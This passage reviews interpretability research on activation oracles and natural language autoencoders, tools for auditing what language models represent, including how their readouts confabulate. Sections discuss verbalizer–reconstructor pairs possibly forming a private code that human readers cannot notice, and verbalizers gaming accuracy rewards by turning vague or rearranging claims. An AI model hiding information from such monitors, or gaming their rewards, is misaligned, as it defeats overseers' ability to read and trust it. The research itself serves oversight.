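Earlier in 2026, Jakkli and colleagues had documented that an oracle's answers could be false or too generic to check. Bauer and colleagues tried to fix both faults by making four changes to how they trained an oracle for Qwen3-8B.

The most effective change was to replace the LatentQA questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought written by the target model in two and wrote a question about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but possibly answerable from the target model's activations on it. To answer them, the oracle had to learn where the reasoning was going, which is closer to what a researcher would want to ask about.

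Bauer and colleagues also gave activations from five neighboring layers to the oracle, whereas Karvonen and colleagues had used one layer at a time. For the task of predicting nearby words, they replaced web text with the target model's own written reasoning. Finally, they doubled the strength of the injected vector, making the formula *h*′ = *h* + 2‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖.

To measure the results, they built AObench, eleven tests with scores adjusted for guessing. One test uses identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it reads more than the tokens. To measure vagueness, a language model judges whether the oracle's description of the target's reasoning is concrete, specific to the problem and possible to prove wrong. The hallucination score, where higher is better, averages four tests. They check whether a description is obviously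 wrong, whether the oracle recognizes the subject (for example, ice cubes rather than hen houses), whether it notices that a problem lacks key information, and whether it can name the numbers in a calculation.

The overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310, while the target model's own reasoning, tested separately, raised it to only 0.274. The hallucination score improved from 68.8% to 84.6% after an early setback. Bauer and colleagues attribute the setback to the new questions, since an oracle that makes more specific claims has more chances to be wrong. The score for specific answers more than doubled, from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers are still vague. These scores are uncertain because the judging models are inconsistent and some results depend on how the prompts are worded. Bauer and colleagues describe the oracle as only marginally more capable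 but substantially easier to use.

The oracle also gives better answers when it receives more activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it averaged 1.26 out of 5 with only the last activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it did better than Qwen3-8B given the full text and the same question. Hallucinations also became less frequent with more activations.

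Asking the same question repeatedly can expose some of the remaining guesses. On a secret-word task, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. The oracle was right in 94.3% of those, but they had to discard four out of five cases.

An oracle's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles, and the one for Gemma 2 9B reported 100% confidence almost every time. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. Agreement among 20 sampled answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, with AUCs from 0.72 to 0.89.

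Scoring every possible answer directly worked better still, raising accuracy from 22–43% to 53–65%, depending on the oracle, with AUCs of at least 0.92. The oracles had evidently picked up more information from the activations than they gave in their free-text answers. But this method needs a list of possible answers, which an auditor looking for an unknown hidden goal doesn't have.

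## How does a natural language autoencoder work, and what does its score measure?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer, a model that describes an activation in text, and a reconstructor, a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the NLA's score. An activation oracle can only learn from questions with known answers, and a question's wording can give the answer away. An NLA avoids both problems because it works without questions.

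Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic invented the method, and Sviatoslav Chalnev invented it independently. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) compares it to translating a text into another language and back, which should produce something close to the original. But the round trip can succeed even when the text in the middle would mislead anyone else who read it, and this is the source of most doubts about NLAs.

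### From an activation to text and back

The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. A program multiplies the activation by a constant, making it much longer than the vectors that normally enter the first layer, and puts it in the placeholder's position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then writes the readout token by token, with some randomness, so it may describe the same activation differently each time.

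The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target model's lower layers, up to the layer the activation came from. For the three Claude models in Anthropic's main evaluations, that layer was two-thirds of the way through the model. The reconstructor reads the readout inside a short prompt, and a final linear step converts its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation. The reconstructor has no access to the text the target model was processing, so any information about this particular activation must come from the readout.

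### Turning the error into a score

Let *h* be the original activation, *z* the readout and AR(*z*) the rebuilt vector, with the vectors rescaled to length 1. Training tries to minimize

*L* = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the two vectors, averaged over many activations and readouts. How small this number can easily get depends on how much the activations vary in the first place. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

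FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation.

Suppose a model had only two possible activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), which were equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from either one is 0.5. If the reconstructor produces about (0.90, 0.44) for the first and (0.44, 0.90) for the second, the squared error is about 0.2 each time, and the FVE is about 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

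An FVE of 0.6 therefore means that reconstructing the vectors from the readouts gives 60% less squared error than guessing the average vector every time. The formula uses only vectors, so the score does not measure how many of the statements in the readouts are true.

### Training the two halves

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, run the target model on them, and keep the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same cut-off text and lists the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next, ending with a description of the last token. The verbalizer learns to produce this list from the activation, and the reconstructor learns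 to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the FVE is usually 0.3 to 0.4.

Claude writes these lists from the text alone, without seeing any activations, so they are guesses about what a model might be "thinking". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions steer Claude toward certain answers and introduce unknown biases. The style of the lists, with short paragraphs and topic headings, persists through all later training.

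The next stage, reinforcement learning, needs no more lists from Claude. The verbalizer writes several candidate readouts for an activation, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. Each candidate's reward is based on −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², so a smaller error gives a higher reward. For the activation at the end of the atomic-number prompt, one candidate might describe a chemistry question and another a chemistry question about iron. If the second gives a closer reconstruction, training makes the verbalizer more likely to mention iron. The reconstructor trains on the same readouts at the same time to reduce its error. A penalty for straying too far from a reference model's word probabilities helps keep the verbalizer's readouts in recognizable English.

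Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added about the same amount.

The reward doesn't measure whether a readout is true, but the readouts also became more informative during training on tests where the researchers knew what an activation should contain. Some of these gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. The readouts' writing quality declined steadily. Throughout training, the Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the NLAs for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of the five tests. This is a reason not to rank NLAs for different models by their FVE, although the comparison is imperfect because the target models differ.

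### What it costs

The NLA for Google's Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which raised its FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The oracle for Qwen3-8B needed only ten hours on one processor, though its target model is less than a third the size. An NLA seems to keep working on other fine-tuned versions of its target model, which would spare researchers from training a new one for each version, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully.

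Running an NLA also takes a lot of compute. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens of output, so reading every position in a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer would produce five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider anything much longer impractical and read selected passages instead. A linear probe takes almost no compute to run by comparison.

Anthropic released the training code for NLAs and a website where anyone can try them on several open models. Much of the criticism below comes from outside researchers who used these releases.

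### Chalnev's version

Chalnev built a smaller NLA for Qwen3-8B, warm-starting it on about 50,000 examples of the kind used to train activation oracles, without any summaries written by Claude. Its readouts were at most 128 tokens long.

To check whether the descriptions were specific, Chalnev had the NLA describe and rebuild 1,000 activations, then found which original was closest to each rebuilt vector. The closest original was the correct one 95.7% of the time, and the correct one was among the five closest 99.1% of the time. Chalnev cautions that this mostly confirms that the round trip from vector to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good.

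For example, in a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the readout at "She" described a Sarah who gives away marbles. It correctly captured a female character giving away countable things, which may be enough to pick the activation out of a thousand unrelated ones. But someone who used the readout to learn about Alice would get both her name and what she gave away wrong.

The readouts also left out information that was present in the activations. On each of six classification tasks, a linear probe on the last activation beat GPT-5 answering from the readout. For sentence sentiment, the probe scored 88.5% and GPT-5 scored 72.5%. In another test, Qwen received expressions such as "4 * 7 = ", and the NLA described the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, the readouts never gave the correct answer in 50 attempts, and they contained the right first digit about half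 the time. A probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time.

Chalnev blames the training signal, which rewards the verbalizer for writing text that puts the reconstructor into a state similar to the target model's. Guessing the original text is a good way to do that. Like an oracle, the verbalizer can also add conclusions that the activation never contained.

### Editing a readout to change the model

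The couplet experiment, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a rabbit into a mouse, tests an NLA without relying on its score. They also changed the words around the rabbit, so "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". With Δ as the vector rebuilt from the edited readout minus the one rebuilt from the original, they changed Claude's activation at the line break to

*h* + *α* ‖*h*‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖.

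The number *α* sets the strength. At *α* = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change. This eliminated "rabbit", but only about half the attempts worked.

The researchers also tried replacing the activation entirely with the vector rebuilt from the edited readout. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning, and the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The failure on Opus may therefore come from reading the wrong layer, but the plan could also be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction could be too inaccurate.

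One objection is that a vector built from the word "mouse" might make Claude write "mouse" even if Claude had no plan for the vector to change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues address this with another edit. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. They then edited the readouts to say that even numbers were penalized, and added the resulting vector at the end of the line of code. Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector added. The edit only replaced a reward with a penalty, so it could not have worked just by promoting the words of the answer. However, the original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

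These experiments are good evidence that the reconstructor can turn a change in English into a change that affects the target model, but weaker evidence that the verbalizer read the plan from the activation. Someone who guessed "rabbit" from the first line of the couplet could write a pair of sentences about rabbits and mice, and the reconstructor might turn them into a similar vector. The edit also tests only the part of the readout that it changes, so the success of the mouse edit doesn't support the invented phrase about a white jacket in the same readout.

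### Why a high score cannot guarantee a true readout

Denamganaï proves that reconstruction scores can fail to distinguish correct descriptions from incorrect ones. In the earlier example about moons, suppose that the activation is (1, 0) when the model defers to the teacher and (0, 1) when it does not. One NLA describes both activations correctly. Another swaps the two descriptions, but its reconstructor has learned to swap them back, so it can score just as well.

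| Activation | Readout of the first NLA | Readout of the second NLA | Vector rebuilt by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), model defers | "follows the teacher" | "ignores the teacher" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), model does not defer | "ignores the teacher" | "follows the teacher" | (0, 1) |

Both NLAs have a perfect FVE of 1, but anyone who reads the second one's output as ordinary English will believe the opposite of the truth every time.

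The general proof is just as short. Let AV be the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor, and *σ* any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one, without ever giving two texts the same replacement. Apply *σ* to everything the verbalizer writes, and have the reconstructor apply the reverse rule *σ*⁻¹ before it starts. The whole round trip is then

(AR ∘ *σ*⁻¹) ∘ (*σ* ∘ AV) = AR ∘ AV,

where ∘ means "applied after". The two rules cancel, so every activation leads to the same rebuilt vector as before, and any score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. What a person learns from the text can change completely, because the person doesn't apply *σ*⁻¹. The rule could even turn every readout into gibberish. No FVE, however high, can therefore guarantee that a reader will come away with true beliefs.

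The proof shows only that an NLA could swap meanings like this. The warm start gives both halves the ordinary meanings of English words, and later training doesn't particularly favor exchanging "follows" and "ignores". Denamganaï also allows that better scores may tend to go with more useful readouts among the NLAs that training actually produces. But in early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something like the gibberish case, with some runs degenerating into garbled text while the FVE went up.

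### An NLA that learned from false explanations

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, tested how much the warm start matters. They trained several NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and varied only the text Claude wrote for the warm start.

In the mildest version, every explanation ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add it to every readout, but reinforcement learning removed it completely within the first 100 of about 780 steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it used up part of the 150-token limit. Zhang and Turner then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the explanations themselves. This mostly disappeared too, with only 0.6% of readouts mentioning Carthage after 200 steps. Training on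 reconstruction is evidently good at removing text that carries no information.

It was much worse at removing false statements. Zhang and Turner trained another NLA with a warm start on explanations in which Claude had been told to make every statement false but related to the text. After the warm start, the reconstructor reached an FVE of 0.33 from these explanations, compared with 0.61 from normal ones. Reinforcement learning then nearly closed the gap, raising the FVE to 0.68 for the NLA that began with false explanations and 0.70 for the normal one.

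A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the claims in the readouts fitted the text. It rated only 0.7% of the first NLA's claims as plausible, and 7.6% of the normal NLA's. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.08% and 21%, so the normal NLA became less accurate about the text as its score rose.

Zhang and Turner offer two explanations for how almost entirely false readouts can score so well. One is that a few true details account for most of the score. Even when Claude was supposed to write only falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the rest. An NLA whose warm start used only that paragraph scored 0.67. The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If texts about exercise reliably lead to false claims about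 exercise books, the reconstructor can learn to infer exercise from a mention of exercise books.

The experiment covers one small model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more plausible claims, although its FVE was only 0.61. This supports the idea that the score is a poor guide to truth, but also suggests that the very low percentages may not carry over to larger models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the reconstruction does depend somewhat on truth, since deleting true claims from Opus readouts increased the error more than deleting false ones. The difference was clear only on average, so it helps little in judging a particular claim.

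### Adding or reversing a single claim

A supervisor could also use the reconstructor to check a statement that matters to them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood audited two NLAs for signs that something in the prompt had influenced the target model. According to Denamganaï, Sood added one sentence to a readout, had the reconstructor rebuild the activation from the longer text, and checked whether the closeness of the match to the original activation indicated if the model had really been influenced.

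In the moons example, the extra sentence might be "The teacher's remark changed the answer." If the reconstructor were sensitive to such facts, adding this sentence should improve the reconstruction when the model would otherwise have answered "Saturn", but not when it would have answered "Jupiter" anyway. Sood concludes that NLAs can describe an influence but do not report whether it changed the outcome. A supervisor could therefore learn from a readout that the model had represented the teacher's remark, and still not know whether the remark changed the answer.

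In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Denamganaï reversed claims in the readouts of one released NLA and reported that this noticeably worsened the reconstruction for only about 2% of the important claims. For the other 98%, the reconstruction was nearly as good even though the readout asserted something different. The FVE for a whole readout is therefore very weak evidence for any one of those claims.

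### Do the two halves share a private code?

The readouts could also carry information in a form that people can't notice, which would be more worrying. The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, for example, certain synonyms or a certain order of paragraphs represent something unrelated to the visible meaning. Rewriting a readout without changing its meaning should destroy such a code and lower the FVE.

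Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased readouts, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting a readout to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more. But these changes also remove content, so a larger drop is expected even if the readouts contain no hidden code. The researchers think a code would probably emerge with enough training.

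Denamganaï tried similar changes on the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations, and measured how far each change moved the rebuilt vector, as a percentage of the angle between that vector and one rebuilt from a different activation's readout. A paraphrase by an outside model moved it by a median of 2.1%, while shuffling the words moved it by 15.2%. Denamganaï takes this to mean that any shared convention mostly concerns word order. However, this is weak evidence of a code, because shuffling the words of an English sentence also destroys its ordinary meaning.

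However, about 5% of the paraphrases moved the vector by more than 25%, even though a judging model had approved them as equivalent, and a person reading the text could not tell which ones these were. For the same amount of changed wording, replacement words from the outside model did more damage than words the verbalizer itself had ranked highly, though the difference was small (*p* = 0.041).

A stricter test replaces the reconstructor with one from another model family, which shouldn't be able to decode a private code shared by the original NLA's two halves. Denamganaï gave readouts from the Qwen NLA to the reconstructor from a Gemma-3-12B NLA, and vice versa. The task was to pick out a true description of a conversation from versions with one or two claims changed. The reconstructor converted the readout and each description into vectors, and the description whose vector was closest to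 the readout's was chosen. The results are gains, where 0% means that the right readout was no more useful than one from another conversation, and 100% means a perfect ranking.

On Qwen's readouts, Qwen's own reconstructor gained 17.8% and Gemma's gained 18.1%. Training with the verbalizer therefore gave no advantage, and a private code can't explain why the gains were so small. On Gemma's readouts, Gemma's own reconstructor did better than Qwen's by 12.2 percentage points, which suggests that Gemma's verbalizer and reconstructor share some conventions. But when Denamganaï paraphrased the true descriptions, Gemma's reconstructor did worse than Qwen's by 18 points, and the reason is unknown.

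Denamganaï also cites work by Audrey Anurin on released NLAs for several open models. One model's reconstructor could use another model's readouts, but the score fell by roughly 20% to 60% of what reinforcement learning had added. Anurin attributes much of the reconstruction quality to common-sense summaries of the prompt, which a different model can use because they are in ordinary English. As the FVE rose during reinforcement learning, the readouts got no better, and sometimes got worse, at revealing behaviors that researchers had trained into the target models.

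## How often are the decoded statements true?

Reconstruction scores can't show whether a readout is true, so several teams have checked the statements directly, usually by comparing them with the text that the target model was processing. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims that an automatic judge could check. The readouts still gave a good idea of what the text was about.

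### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined the errors of their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split each readout into claims that could be checked against the text, judge each claim, and rate how specific it was.

One passage was about Korean historical records. A readout can give the theme of such a passage, such as records of the Joseon dynasty, and it can also give specific details, such as the name of King Jungjong or a supposed quotation. Haiku found support for claims about themes more often than for claims about details. The false claims were usually still close to the subject. For example, the NLA mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, which would fit the passage well but do not appear in it.

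An NLA reads one activation at a time, so researchers can also check whether a claim recurs at neighboring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the last ten tokens of each passage and counted how often each claim from the final readout appeared in the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. A false claim that arises by chance in one sample will often be absent from the next token's readout, whereas information that persists in the activations should keep appearing. Recurrence is still weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because neighboring activations are similar and the same verbalizer produces every readout.

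The reconstructor depends more on true claims than on false ones, but only on average, so it is less useful for checking an individual claim. Among false claims, it depended more on those related to the text than on unrelated ones. This may be why training doesn't eliminate near misses, since mentioning the wrong annals still points the reconstructor toward Korean history.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLAs for their themes and trust a detail more when it recurs. They derived these rules from claims about the text, using a judge that sometimes made mistakes. It is much harder to check whether the rules also hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

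### Counting the unsupported claims

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, put numbers on the problem. They used one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges, each with different material to read:

- The utility judge reads only the readout and answers multiple-choice questions about the source text or the target model's behavior.
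- The source-support judge reads the readout and the source text, and labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported. It skips predictions about later text and claims about hidden computation.
- The writing judge reads only the readout and marks passages that are unclear, repetitive or inconsistent.

The table gives some of their results for the four released NLAs.

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the readout's tokens in such claims | Correct answers on 12 classification tasks | Correct continuation picked from ten |
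|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

The classification tasks ask about properties such as topic, sentiment, language and grammatical tense, and a readout can get these right while getting names wrong. In one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a man whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The readout gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but a reader would still learn that the text was revealing someone's real name.

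A statement can be "unsupported" without being false. In the earlier example about moons, a judge would mark "an astronomy worksheet" as unsupported because the prompt mentions no worksheet. But if the target model's activation did represent the question as coming from a worksheet, the readout would have described it correctly. Some of the claims in the table may be correct in this way, though it is hard to explain three different real names for one man like this.

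In Zhang and Turner's experiment, a different judge rated only 7.6% of claims from a normally trained Qwen2.5-7B NLA as plausible, close to the 7.4% that Lek and colleagues found supported for the released one. According to Denamganaï, Blank and colleagues found that nearly every NLA readout in their benchmark contained at least one claim that the surrounding text contradicted.

It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for the Claude models. Lek and colleagues repeated Anthropic's method on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and the Swiss model Apertus-v1.5-8B, and found that errors increased as the FVE rose. The correlation between the FVE and their confabulation index was 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. These correlations overstate the problem, because the index gives half its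 weight to writing defects and any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate. The share of bad claims and the share of the text they took up each rose by at most 11 percentage points. Claude's larger size might explain why the two teams' results differ, but the teams also used different judges and texts.

The readouts became more informative at the same time. Lek and colleagues measured this with pairs of similar source texts that give opposite answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" would form such a pair for the question "Who lent the book?" Without a readout, the utility judge gave the right answer a probability of 50%. With the correct readout, the probability averaged 60% to 67% before reinforcement learning, depending on the model, and 68% to 82% later in training. (These are geometric averages, converted from the paper's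 logarithmic scores.) With the readout for the other text in the pair, the probability of the right answer fell to between 8% and 20% late in training. The readouts therefore carried details that distinguished the paired texts.

### Picking the true account from a lineup

A readout with many errors could still help someone reject a false description of what the model had processed. Denamganaï tested this with the lineups from the search for private codes. Those lineups came from about 100 real conversations between people and chatbots. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account of one aspect, such as the topic or the user's request, and then up to eight false versions that each changed one or two claims. One false version changed an adventure about "reality-shifting" to one about "time-traveling".

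Several filters removed faulty lineups. The words introduced by each change could not appear in the conversation, and a judge with access to the conversation had to pick the true account whether it came first or second. Checking both orders mattered because the judge favored the first account, assigning it an average probability of 69% when both were true.

In the main test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read an NLA's description of one activation near the end of the conversation and picked the best-fitting account from one true and eight false ones. A correct choice scored 1. A wrong choice scored 7/16, or about 0.44, because the true account was counted as losing to the chosen one and tying with the other seven. Guessing therefore averages 0.5.

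A judge can do better than 0.5 with no real evidence, because each false account is an edited copy of the true one and the edits may leave traces. Denamganaï measured this by giving the judge a readout from a different conversation. The score with the wrong readout is the floor, and the gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right readout covers:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor).

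For Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or about 12%, with a 95% interval from 4.5% to 19.1%. The gain for Gemma-3-12B was 26%. When Denamganaï reworded the true accounts to share less wording with the false ones, the gains hardly changed, at 12.5% for Qwen and 25% for Gemma.

The same judge gained 99.7% on Qwen's lineups when it read the conversation, and 92% with the reworded accounts. These scores are high partly because the filters had already removed accounts that a reader of the conversation might get wrong. But a much smaller model that played no part in filtering the false accounts still gained 63% from the conversation. This model only estimates whether one text implies another. The readouts evidently lacked most of the details needed to tell the accounts apart.

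Picking the right conversation was far easier. When Denamganaï replaced the false accounts with true accounts of other conversations, the gain from Qwen's readouts rose to 73%. A readout usually contains enough to identify the conversation it came from, but it doesn't reliably show exactly what happened there.

Other decoders did not solve the problem. The judge gained 19% from the answers of an activation oracle for Gemma, and at most 7% from the logit lens. Neither decoder was tested under ideal conditions, though. The oracle received only the request "Describe this text.", which was not among its training questions. Denamganaï gave the judge the logit lens's output as a raw list of 30 tokens from one layer.

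Even the small gains may be overestimates. A readout from the wrong conversation can mislead the judge, which lowers the baseline and makes the right readout look more helpful than it is. Lek and colleagues' paired texts show that this effect can be large, and Denamganaï acknowledges it as a limitation.

### Are the details in the activation at all?

The verbalizer may lose details that the activation contains, or the activation may never have contained them. A target model doesn't need to copy every name in a conversation into the vector at its last token, because later layers can look up a name at the position where it occurred. An NLA that reads only the last vector would then have to leave the name out or make one up.

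Denamganaï trained a linear probe to predict a numerical summary of the conversation from the same activation. The probe gained 17% on Qwen's lineups. With the reworded accounts it gained only 5%, which is indistinguishable from zero, so this simple method couldn't find the details either.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto) audits 1,517 specific claims from the same released NLA's readouts of web text. Only about 2% were grounded, meaning that reversing them noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The figure ranges from 1.6% to 4.2%, depending on how much worse the reconstruction must get to count. These percentages don't directly measure truth, because a reconstructor can depend on a false claim. They are also lower bounds, because in a control test the method detected topics known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

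Dingeto's probe results are more informative about what the activations contain. After correction for chance, the probes recovered the gist of the text with about 18% accuracy and specific facts with about 6%. Averaging the activations over many positions raised accuracy on the gist to about 50%, so a single activation holds only part of the gist, too. Dingeto concludes that most of the missing specifics are not in the activation. This may go too far, since the paper also finds that the target model's own last step can use some of these specifics from late layers. A detail could be present in a form that a general-purpose probe misses.

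If many details are missing from the vectors, better training could stop the verbalizer from inventing them but could not make it report them correctly.

### Giving credit for partial information

An ordinary NLA's reconstructor makes one best guess at the activation. Lek and colleagues show that, because of this, a verbalizer can earn no reward for a true and useful statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a readout correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out two of the four options, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so no single guess suits both. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without the readout, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2.

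In general, if *μ* is the average of all the activations that fit a readout, and every vector has length 1, the smallest average error that the reconstructor can achieve is

2 − 2‖*μ*‖.

A statement that leaves *μ* unchanged does not improve this error, however many possibilities it excludes.

Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation, using the readout as a guide. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, moves it to (0.55, 0.5). This point is almost as close to (0, 1) as to (1, 0). Without the readout, the best estimate is a compromise, about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. A readout of "horizontal" rules out (0, 1), so the best estimate becomes about (0.91, 0) and the error falls below 0.01. Flow-NLA adds up the errors over many noise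 levels and rewards the verbalizer for readouts that make the total small. In the example with four directions, the reward for "horizontal" is about one bit, because the word halves the number of options.

The method reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Accuracy on the classification tasks stayed within a percentage point of that of the ordinary NLAs. The judge's ability to predict whether the target model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification fell by two points for Qwen and four for Apertus, and rose by two for Gemma. The method also reduced the number of writing defects.

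Most claims were still unsupported. The argument about the four directions explains why Flow-NLA can reward partial information, but not why it should produce fewer falsehoods. Flow-NLA still rewards any wording that helps predict the activation, whether or not the wording is true. Lek and colleagues treat the reduction as an experimental result and caution that other differences between the training runs could have contributed.

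### Rewarding true claims

Another approach is to reward the verbalizer for being accurate. Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained an NLA for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then continued for 50 steps with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text before the activation, four possible continuations and a group of readouts, and gave each readout a score *s* from 1 to 9. The training program then added

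*β*(*s* − 5)/4

to the reward for reconstruction, so a score above 5 helped and a score below 5 hurt. The researchers set *β* so that these scores caused about half of the variation in the total reward.

The scoring instructions gave the most credit for specific, correct claims and penalized mistakes heavily. They gave almost no credit for true but vague statements, to discourage evasive answers. Claims that Opus could not check, such as those about the model's inner state, did not affect the score.

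The 50 training steps substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text. The readouts became somewhat worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, but did not meaningfully decline otherwise. Opus both gave the rewards and graded the final claims, so some of the improvement may come from learning what Opus accepts.

When Bazzani and Mossing extended the supervision, penalizing false claims throughout training, the readouts contained fewer false claims, but apparently because they became vague and hedged. For example, one text advertised a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA's readout placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The readout from the NLA with longer supervision described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting". This is more accurate because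 it omits the false locations, but it conveys little beyond the theme, which the ordinary readout also got right.

One would expect this if the activation often lacks the right details. A verbalizer that can't tell which university the text mentions can avoid a penalty only by not naming one. The short phase of supervision also increased vagueness slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6 on the researchers' scale.

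Rewards can also change the readouts without improving them. Dingeto tried two ways of rewarding a verbalizer for grounded claims. The scores rose, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed the units counted for the reward.

A reward that checks claims against the text is also limited for oversight, because it doesn't directly penalize false claims about suspicion, intention or deception, which no text can settle. Training with this reward might make an NLA's claims about these more accurate too, or it might improve only the claims a judge can check. The experiments don't show which.

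### Recovering the text first

Activation oracles extract information and answer a question in a single step, which makes errors hard to trace. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, separate these tasks in a method called AVPO. One model, the inverter, tries to recover the source text from the activation at its last token. A second model then answers questions from the recovered text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can read the recovered text and see whether the mistake was already there.

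The inverter first trains on pairs of activations and texts of up to 64 tokens. It then produces eight attempts at each text, and a scoring program rates every attempt *x̂* against the original *x* by

*R* = 0.35 *G* + 0.35 *D* + 0.30 *A*.

*G* measures whether a model can use the attempt to answer a question about the main point, and *D* measures the same for a detail. *A* compares the proper names and numbers in the two texts. Further training makes the inverter more likely to write the better of two attempts and less likely to write the worse one. Training on only the better attempts barely helped.

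Zhao and colleagues report that AVPO, with the small Qwen3-4B as the inverter, scored an average of 0.62 on questions about main points and details when decoding activations from Llama 3.1 8B. An activation oracle scored 0.42, and the best earlier decoder they tested scored 0.49. The comparison did not include NLAs. As in the experiment by Bazzani and Mossing, one model provided both the rewards and the final grades, which probably favors AVPO.

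A test on 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes avoids this problem by using a fixed rule to check the patients' names. The earlier decoders invented names for 87% to 99% of the patients, while AVPO did so for only 10%. But AVPO mostly avoided inventing names by leaving them out, and it gave the correct name just 3% of the time, compared with 1% to 9% for the others. The reward did not cause these omissions, since the inverter had invented names for only 6% of patients before it was trained with the reward.

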